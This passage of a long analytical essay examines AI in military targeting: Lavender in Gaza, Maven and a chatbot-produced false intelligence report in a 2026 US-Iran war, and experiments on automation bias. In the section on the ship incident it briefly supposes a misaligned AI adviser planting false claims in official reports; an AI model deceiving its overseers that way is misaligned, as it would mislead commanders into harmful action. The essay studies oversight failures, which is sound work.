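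The figure of 3,700 is rough even as an estimate of wrong names. The officers said only that the sample contained "several hundred" people. If it contained 300, the usual margin of error would put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people on a list of 37,000.

The margin of error also holds only if the sample was typical of the later lists, which is doubtful. B. said that on days when no one scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold. People with lower scores look less like known militants, so more of them were probably listed by mistake.

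The 10 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification, and the 10 per cent would be too low even for the names they examined.

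Errors could also arise after a man was listed. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The army could then correctly list a militant but target a house with a different man in it. It is unclear whether the sample would have revealed this.

The brief human review could do little about any of these problems. Officers listened for a male voice because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female voice suggested that the machine was wrong. The check could not catch a civilian man wrongly marked as a fighter. Petrov could test his computer's alarm against what he knew of American strategy, but this check gave officers no evidence of whether a man was a fighter.

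None of this proves that people would have made a better list. Nobody has published an error rate for names that Israeli analysts chose without Lavender, and B. may be right that angry soldiers would have done worse. But Lavender's reported accuracy doesn't show whether a junior member was worth attacking at home, or how many people would die with him.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

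The statement also denied that the army had set general limits on civilian deaths. It said that commanders weigh the expected harm against the military advantage for each target and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons that aircraft can release accurately, and said that the clear majority of the army's munitions were precision-guided. It "outright" rejected the claim that the army had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

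The denial is weakest on what the software does. The lecturer from Unit 8200 described machine learning that rated people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the army does not try to predict membership. Calling the software a "database" does not help the denial much, since a database can store such ratings. In November 2023 the army had also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, though that phrase could refer to the Gospel, which is used to target buildings.

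The army and the officers partly describe different things, because the army cites its directives on reviewing targets while the officers describe what they did on shift. A rule requiring independent examination could have existed while staff in a target room ignored it. However, the officers also say that the army itself approved the shorter check. This directly contradicts the army's statement, and no public document settles which account is correct.

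In the dispute over bombs, three of Abraham's sources were talking only about junior militants on Lavender's list. US intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45 per cent of the munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided, according to a CNN report that Abraham cites. But that figure is an average for the whole air campaign, so it cannot show which bombs the army used on those militants.

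### Loss of control or policy

Specialists who spoke to +972 Magazine rejected the idea, held by some commentators when Abraham's investigation appeared, that machines were killing at will, beyond their operators' control. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said the technology was problematic but that the way the army used it came down to human decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records the harshest critics' description of Lavender as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" that serves a state policy of killing from the air, which the army denies.

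A failure of control and a deliberate choice of loose rules can cause the same destruction, but they call for different remedies. Control fails when the people responsible get a result they did not intend or cannot correct. Loose rules are a deliberate choice when those people know roughly what the rules will do and keep them anyway. Better software or training might fix a failure of control but would do little about a choice, because the people in charge are already getting the results they accepted.

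Most of the officers' testimony suggests that the army acted by choice. It measured Lavender's error rate before relying on the list, and then accepted the errors. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. When officers lowered the threshold, the system produced more names. When the army cut the permitted number of civilian deaths to five, B. found it "really difficult for us to attack", because a family at home was enough to rule out a strike. The army then raised the number again. Commanders who could slow and speed up a campaign this way had a good deal of control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

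The reviewers had much less control. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers had about 20 seconds for each check and only a voice to go on, and they were told to treat Lavender's result much like an order. They lacked the time and information that meaningful control requires and, in practice, most of the authority. Amoroso and colleagues' phrase "procedural façade of control" fits this arrangement well. Habit may have played a part, since B. recalled that officers checked more at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. This resembles automation bias, which is easier to test cleanly in experiments than in a war. But the reviewers lost control mainly because their superiors decided that the short check was enough.

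One episode suggests that senior commanders may also have lost some control. A source told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later considered this a serious decision and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". Senior commanders may have wanted this kind of initiative, or they may not have known how many people their staff were tracking. One officer's testimony is not enough to establish which.

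The army says its directives required an independent examination and a separate judgment about civilian deaths for every target. If that is true, and the officers' account of their work is also true, the high command had lost control of its own target rooms, even though its software was doing what it was built to do. If the army approved the short check and the fixed limits, as the officers say, then the practice was policy and the army's statement misdescribes it. The army can avoid both conclusions only if the officers are substantially wrong about what they did.

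### What the software made possible

The software mattered even though the loose rules were a choice. Without it, the army could not have applied a policy of attacking every junior member, because it did not know who they were and needed days of work to approve one home strike. It would have needed far more analysts or a much shorter list. Lavender removed that obstacle, and its scores made the results look precise. The technology journalist Brian Merchant told +972 Magazine that AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, object for a related reason to words such as "support" and "assist", which imply that the software strengthens the human role when it may weaken it.

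It is harder to say how many deaths resulted from the software. In November 2023, Abraham reported in *Israel's Calculated Bombing of Gaza Reveals Mass Murder Intent* that three things had probably contributed to the destruction: wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths, and an AI system that produced more targets than ever before. Commanders decided the first two, and neither required AI.

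The timing also supports this. The army began bombing on 7 October but, by the officers' account, gave Lavender general approval only about two weeks later. B. said that in the first week they attacked "almost without considering collateral damage". So the limits were already loose before officers had permission to adopt the lists automatically. But B. also mentioned junior militants whom AI had marked in that first week, when Lavender was supposed to be only an auxiliary tool, so the order of events is not entirely clear.

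Without Lavender, some of the bombs would probably have hit other targets. One officer called the junior militants "garbage targets" but still considered attacking them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises as a deterrent. A campaign without the lists might therefore have destroyed more empty towers and far fewer occupied family homes. The difference would have mattered a great deal, since according to another officer, most of the people killed in a strike on a home were usually women and children.

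Fear of a faster enemy weighed on Captain Rogers in the Gulf but seems to have played little part in the 20-second check. An officer has more time to decide about a man asleep at home than about an aircraft flying towards a ship. The hurry came from superiors who, according to B., shouted for more targets whenever the list ran low. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, presents evidence suggesting that the military's AI tools improved speed more than accuracy, although outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

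Two records would do much to settle the dispute. The order that approved the use of Lavender's lists in October 2023 would show whether commanders had authorised the short check, and a log of how many names the reviewers rejected would show whether any of them used their power to refuse.

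## AI in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used Maven to find and rank targets, and its analysts were starting to use chatbots. Two episodes from the war have since led senators to ask for investigations. On the first day, American forces hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The role of AI in that strike is unclear. The account of the second episode comes entirely from four unnamed people, who said that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship later in the spring because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot.

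### A language model inside Maven

Maven, built by the American data company Palantir, used Anthropic's language model Claude during the war. According to a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks, Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets at a pace unimaginable five years earlier. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon the same year over autonomous weapons.

Maven's older parts recognise images and merge data. A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) adds the ability to work with documents. An officer could ask in ordinary English which reports mention a certain base, get a summary of them, or have the program draft the reasons for ranking one target above another. Public accounts mostly do not distinguish what Claude did from what the older parts did, so it is hard to tell whether Claude proposed targets itself or mainly summarised what other software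 had found.

A language model also makes errors harder to see. A vehicle-recognition program usually gives a label and a confidence score, and an analyst can check the label against the photograph. When a language model makes a mistake, the false sentence is as fluent as the true ones around it. Specialists call such plausible inventions "hallucinations".

The commentary's author also worries that AI could make mistakes harder to investigate. After a 2021 US strike in Kabul hit the wrong target, military reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, because people had done the reasoning and could answer questions about it. If software nominates a target through reasoning that no one can follow, the next review may find that the target was wrong without finding out why.

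The Pentagon had decided before the war to spread AI tools widely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy", which Ynetnews describes as an effort to remove barriers and give AI to roughly three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification. It included projects for battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes the memo's phrase "democratizing AI experimentation". Deals with suppliers followed, including a reported one in February for the Grok model and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

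There is a reasonable case for giving many staff access to AI tools. Staff who have no approved chatbot may use a public one, which is worse for secrecy, and an organisation learns what a tool is bad at partly by letting many people try it. But US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies were using different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that there was no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before anyone acts on it.

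### A thousand strikes in a day

Commentators on the war often cite a figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours. The War on the Rocks article calculates that this leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision, a pace the existing review processes were not designed for.

Eighty-six seconds is the average gap between strikes, and many teams can work at once. If 20 people were on duty at all times, they could together give each strike almost half an hour of one person's time. Planners also normally choose fixed targets, such as bases and command posts, well before a war begins, which leaves far more than one day for checking them. But staff must also examine the candidates they reject, and each strike needs several people's attention. So the tempo alone does not prove that reviewers were rushed. That also depends on how many reviewers there were and how many targets they turned down.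 The figure also covers the whole campaign, and it does not show how many of the thousand targets came from Maven or how many strikes the same forces would have managed without it.

A high volume of strikes is a problem even when every reviewer has enough time. If two in every hundred entries on a target list were out of date and nobody caught them, a campaign of 100 strikes a day would hit two wrong places daily, and a campaign of 1,000 would hit 20. A military that strikes ten times as fast has to cut its error rate by nine tenths to keep the daily number of wrongful strikes from rising.

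Speed also leaves less time for questions that no database can answer. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for many deaths, who is hiding in a compound. A strike would be legal, but he is in contact with a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire, the compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Somebody has to weigh the chance of killing him against the likely collapse of the talks, and that takes time and political knowledge.

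Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. They were warning of a risk, and their testimony is not evidence of what happened in any particular strike. A person familiar with the military's policy shared the concern, telling CNN that the use of AI in targeting was "definitely something that is ramping up" and that there were still no clear guidelines to ensure that a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

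The War on the Rocks article proposes keeping the speed and using AI for the checking too, as a "red team" that constantly challenges its own side's target recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is attractive because a machine can check as fast as another can propose. But it would probably work better against faulty reasoning than against faulty data, because a second program that relies on the same old photograph would approve the same wrong building.

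### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, reportedly in part because of old photographs. The strikes killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No American targeting error this century had killed as many children. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, from the progressive American news site Common Dreams, gives a count of 120 children. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, puts the total at almost 200 children and adults.

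The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March. Officials have said it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released the report. In mid-October, people familiar with the discussions said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Until the report appears, the public has only press accounts of what investigators found and allegations from politicians, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

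| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school | Military investigators, in preliminary findings that reached the press in early March | Fairly firm, though the full findings remain unpublished |
| The targeting information was out of date | The same investigators; CNN and Bloomberg later gave similar accounts | Fairly firm, for the same reason |
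| Commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date | CNN | Reported, with no public official finding |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg, describing what Pentagon investigators had discovered | Reported, with no public account of what the AI did |
| AI targeting platforms have repeatedly produced false results | Three Democratic senators, in a letter | An allegation about AI targeting in general |

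No published official finding establishes that AI played a part in the strike. Bloomberg's report is a serious reason to think it did, because it describes the investigators' own conclusions. But "over-reliance on AI" could mean several things, and choosing between them is guesswork for now. Maven might have repeated an old human mistake by carrying over an outdated entry for a military site and ranking it highly. An image-recognition program might have made a new mistake by mislabelling the building. Or the software might have worked normally, but staff expected too much of it and skipped a fresh look at the site because it listed the target as confirmed. The reports of outdated imagery fit the first and third explanations better than the second.

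The remedies would differ too. Better image recognition would not correct an old entry that everyone had stopped questioning, but a rule that somebody must look at a recent photograph before each strike might have saved the school in all three cases.

The strike could also have happened without AI, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. A Tomahawk flies to a location that people choose, so its accuracy doesn't help when the location is wrong. If AI did make a difference, it may have done so by lengthening the target list. With fewer targets to prepare, staff would have had more time to update the information on each one and might have dropped a doubtful entry.

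CNN's report of an ignored warning suggests a different explanation. If the commanders received the warning, they had a reason to use their veto, and the problem was not that the software had hidden the truth from them. They may have had no time to follow it up, thought it unimportant, or trusted the target list more than the person who warned them. Only the last would be automation bias, and the published accounts do not show which it was. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision may well be true of Minab, in which case having a human decide did not prevent the children's deaths.

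President Trump told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." Democrats in Congress want more than that. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful", and the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon hand over its final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline is weak because it starts only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon says the investigation is still incomplete.

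### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

Two days after the hearing, on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen disclosed the ship incident on CNN. US Special Operations Command Pacific, headquartered in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave this intelligence to a chatbot and asked about it.

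The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases. It answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The answer was wrong, according to CNN's sources, and the analyst did not notice.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report that looked like any other, and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

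All four of CNN's sources said that the military had moved towards an operation, but they described different preparations. According to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The two accounts are compatible, but each detail comes from only two people.

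Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had prepared it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", which presumably means the nuclear claim had no basis, but there is no public evidence about the cargo. CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound, according to AFP's account in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear who asked for the second look at the report, what made them suspicious, and how senior the officers who approved the preparations were.

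It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used. Its access to secret intercepts suggests a government system, but the analyst could have copied secret material into another tool, and CNN could not establish whether the product was commercial. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff" with cosmetic changes.

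The story also has only one origin, CNN's report, so other outlets repeating it does not corroborate it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately answer AFP. Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to demand an immediate investigation. They also asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give investigators unrestricted access to the records of the ship and Minab cases, and of any others that had not become public. Their letter gives the story some support, since senators can receive classified briefings, but it followed CNN's report and does not confirm it.

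Some retellings have made the incident more dramatic or less precise. Engadget writes that the US military nearly attacked the ship, although CNN's sources described a boarding. The title of Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) also gets the date wrong, because the near miss happened in the spring and was only disclosed in September. Slashdot was summarising a Guardian opinion article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of large language models. In October, Slashdot still described the episode as not independently verified.

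### Why an adviser without power came so close

The chatbot could not launch an aircraft or send anyone to board a ship, but it could supply the kind of statement that the military already had people and procedures to act on. The second use of AI seems to have mattered as much as the first. The standard format of an intelligence report suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Here nobody had, and readers could not see that the central claim came from a chatbot. If the analyst had sent the commanders the chatbot's raw answer, somebody would probably have asked about it sooner.

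The content of the claim also made people hurry. The United States had gone to war over its vow to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, so a ship carrying nuclear components in the Middle East was close to what commanders most feared. If the claim was true, the ship might have left with its cargo while they waited for confirmation, and that would have looked far worse than a cancelled operation. As on the Vincennes, people's expectations made a wrong label easier to believe.

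"It almost started a war", one of CNN's sources said. That claim depends on how China would have reacted, which nobody can now test. An earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks, inspectors in the Saudi port of Dammam then found no such chemicals, and the two governments quarrelled but did not fight. But that inspection took place by agreement. Armed Americans boarding without permission during a war, with military aircraft nearby, would have given both sides more chances to make a second mistake.

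The Yinhe affair also shows that American intelligence could make nearly the same error without a chatbot. In 2026, AI made the error easier to make by letting one analyst with one tool search open and secret sources, reach a conclusion and produce a finished report. That work would ordinarily take longer and perhaps involve more people, any of whom might have recognised the goods on the manifest.

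Gebru and Bender argue that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. The ship incident supports their concern about unreliable AI better than their claim that superintelligence gets too much attention. Nobody has suggested that the chatbot had a goal of its own, but a false claim planted by someone, or produced by a misaligned AI adviser to serve some purpose, could have gone through the same channels in the same official format. An organisation that struggles to catch accidental falsehoods will have at least as much trouble catching deliberate ones.

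### The check that worked

The ship incident is also one of the better recent examples of human review working. The officials who looked again had enough time to trace the claim to its source, enough information to see that the source was wrong, and enough authority to halt an operation already under way. Meaningful human control requires all three. If humans had only been on the loop, they might have discovered the error too late.

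How reassuring this is depends on why they re-examined the intelligence, which is unknown. If the military always does so before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked as designed and would probably work again. If one officer happened to find the report odd, luck played as large a part as Petrov thought it had in his own decision. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. We cannot infer from one caught error how many were missed, and missed errors would be hard to count, because the military may never learn that a strike on an empty warehouse was based on false intelligence.

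The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest in a few minutes, before writing anything. By the time anyone did so, the military had put aircraft and armed teams close to a Chinese ship, where an accident could have happened even if nobody boarded. The Maritime Executive calls the result "merely a misuse of resources", which describes the outcome fairly but understates the risk.

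A simple rule might have led to earlier checks by requiring every report to state which of its claims came from AI and what sources the AI had used. Readers would then have known what to check first. Such a label would lose its value if nearly every report carried it, which may happen under a strategy of giving AI to three million people.

A perfect check of the facts would not have answered the policy adviser's question. If the ship had been carrying nuclear components, someone would still have had to decide whether to board a Chinese vessel during another war.

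### Evidence for a mistaken hunch

The public accounts do not show whether the analyst already suspected the ship. If the analyst did, the chatbot may have strengthened that suspicion. Andrew Moore, a former adviser to US Central Command, reportedly warned that AI can gather thousands of items in support of a mistaken hunch.

A hypothetical example shows why that is dangerous. Suppose a system can search 200,000 records connected with a shipping company, and one in a hundred looks suspicious for an innocent reason, such as a misspelt address or a machine part with both civilian and military uses. A search for suspicious records will then return about 2,000, even if the company's ship is carrying nothing illegal. The analyst needs to compare that with the number for a ship carrying illegal cargo. If that number is 2,050, the analyst has learned very little from the search, although 2,000 items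 look like an overwhelming case. Before AI, an analyst with a bad hunch would have run out of time after finding perhaps 20 such items, and a case based on 20 items is easier to doubt.

An opinion piece summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* argues that AI can amplify its users' biases because people phrase their questions according to what they already believe. Its author, who has studied decision-making in crises, recalls that in 2011 President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence and disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. An AI system might have merged their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent, which would have looked more precise than their opinions while hiding what they disagreed about. The author also expects several agencies to rely on the same underlying models, so their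 reports may agree without being independent.

This argument rests on imagined cases, and an analyst can ask a chatbot for innocent explanations of a manifest as quickly as for guilty ones, though people under pressure may not do so. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to such tools may trust them too readily. That is an impression, but an experiment could test it by giving people with different amounts of experience the same false answer and counting how many of them check it.

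## Experiments on people who must approve a machine's advice

Psychologists and political scientists have run several experiments of roughly this kind. A volunteer makes a judgment, a machine gives its answer, and the volunteer then keeps or changes the first judgment. Because the researchers know the right answer and control when the machine is wrong, they can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice, which is rarely possible in a war.

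Following bad advice in this way is called automation bias, and it has two forms. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radar operator ignores an incoming missile that the computer did not flag. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. The same person can show both, by trusting a machine on a hard case and overruling it on an easy one. The experiments below measure errors of commission but not of omission.

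### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how sure they were.

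A robot then gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The volunteers never learned whether their answers were right. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so volunteers could not avoid harm by never firing. The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision belonged to the volunteer. It did not process the pictures. It agreed with the volunteer in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer.

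| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online volunteers did worse than a coin toss when the robot disagreed with them. This can happen because their first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent to about 63, and the online group's from 65 to about 53.

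The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred as readily to a projection as to a life-size humanoid in the room. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that showed its answer in a text box, which is closer to how military software usually looks.

It is less clear whether the volunteers behaved foolishly, because someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is good should take its advice. The students who gave way had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who held firm. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often, and the online group thought it was better at the task than they were.

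Holbrook and colleagues thought that so much disagreement might have made people suspect that the robot was faulty. But two independent judges who are each right 72 per cent of the time disagree on about 40 per cent of questions, or roughly five in 12. The random robot disagreed on six of the 12. With no feedback, the students could hardly have told it from a robot as good as themselves. Their mistake was to assume from the start that a machine that talked sensibly about images could also read them.

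The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred just as much to a confident stranger.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, included human advisers in their experiment. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

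After most answers, an adviser offered an opinion. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers most often for a human adviser when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished program to do better than a half-trained person.

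Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people who knew a moderate amount about AI changed their answers most often after AI advice. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest score changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent around the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

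The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including the good ones. Someone who ignored all the advice would score zero on this measure but miss every useful correction. A second result is more relevant to good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, roughly half of the changes that made an answer better or worse were improvements if their AI score was low, compared with nearly 70 per cent if it was high. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions about AI.

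The task may have been too hard for the public. Each of the five practice rounds had two possible answers, so guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The average respondent got 2.65, even without time pressure. So many people were probably guessing when the advice arrived, and someone who is guessing loses little by following it.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment*, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy gave the same test to 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

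The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, which showed all the information needed for a correct answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (plus or minus about four points) and the public 18.2 per cent (plus or minus about three).

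The researchers suggest that military education may explain this large difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in other ways. They took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and all attended an American academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52, which is barely above guessing. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for academy membership. If education made the difference, it was probably something other than lessons about AI, such as practice in deciding under pressure.

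The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The researchers interpret this as well-judged trust, but the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. Cadets could not have known this, and it is normally sensible to trust a tested system more. Still, people who pay the most attention to such labels might be the most easily misled by a false one.

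### Too little trust

The same study reports that people rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. It found algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. If so, the main worry about military AI should be that people will reject good advice, rather than the usual one that they will accept bad advice.

The 44 per cent is best read as an upper limit on how often people rejected correct advice, and the true rate could be much lower. The study describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed. Each cadet faced five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560,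 and the study counts 1,592. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI confirm it and left the answer alone would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

They also cite the Vincennes as a case of harmful aversion to a machine's advice, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The Navy's inquiry does not support that account, because Aegis could not tell aircraft types apart and so gave the crew no identification to reject.

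Service members' opinions provide better evidence of distrust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparable power. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control, and when there was international oversight. Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines.

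His officers described what they would trust, but they did not have to approve anything. An officer can want human control and still approve the fortieth proposal of a night shift without checking it carefully. The preference for human control might even reduce checking if everyone trusts the system more because someone else is reviewing it.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study with a similar limit, compared advice on military ethical dilemmas from a robot and from a human. People who heard the robot often doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way, and written reasons cannot show how much the advice influenced them. The question also differs from the one in the drone task. People may reject a machine's advice on whether a killing is right and still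 accept its advice on who is in the building.

Distrusting a machine can be as dangerous as trusting it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that simply putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The example is good, but a launch is a physical problem that engineers can test thousands of times. Telling fighters from civilians is harder to test because often nobody learns the right answer afterwards.

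### How many errors a partial check lets through

The value of a reviewer depends on both failings, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's proposals is wrong and that reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

If a machine makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them (10 per cent) are wrong, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors will stop 40 and approve the other 60.

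Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If *f* is the share of correct proposals they reject, the correct proposals they approve make up (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*) of all proposals. The table applies this formula to the same 1,000 proposals.

| Review | Wrong, approved | Correct, approved | Correct, rejected | Share of approved proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
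| *c* = 40%, *f* = 0 | 60 | 900 | 0 | 6.3% |
| *c* = 40%, *f* = 10% | 60 | 810 | 90 | 6.9% |
| *c* = 40%, *f* = 40% | 60 | 540 | 360 | 10% |
| *c* = 90%, *f* = 10% | 10 | 810 | 90 | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, reviewers reject 40 per cent of correct and wrong proposals alike, as they would if they crossed out 400 names at random. They prevent 40 wrongful strikes, but the remaining strikes are no more accurate than before. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that a review is working. Reviewers add judgment only if they reject wrong proposals more often than correct ones.

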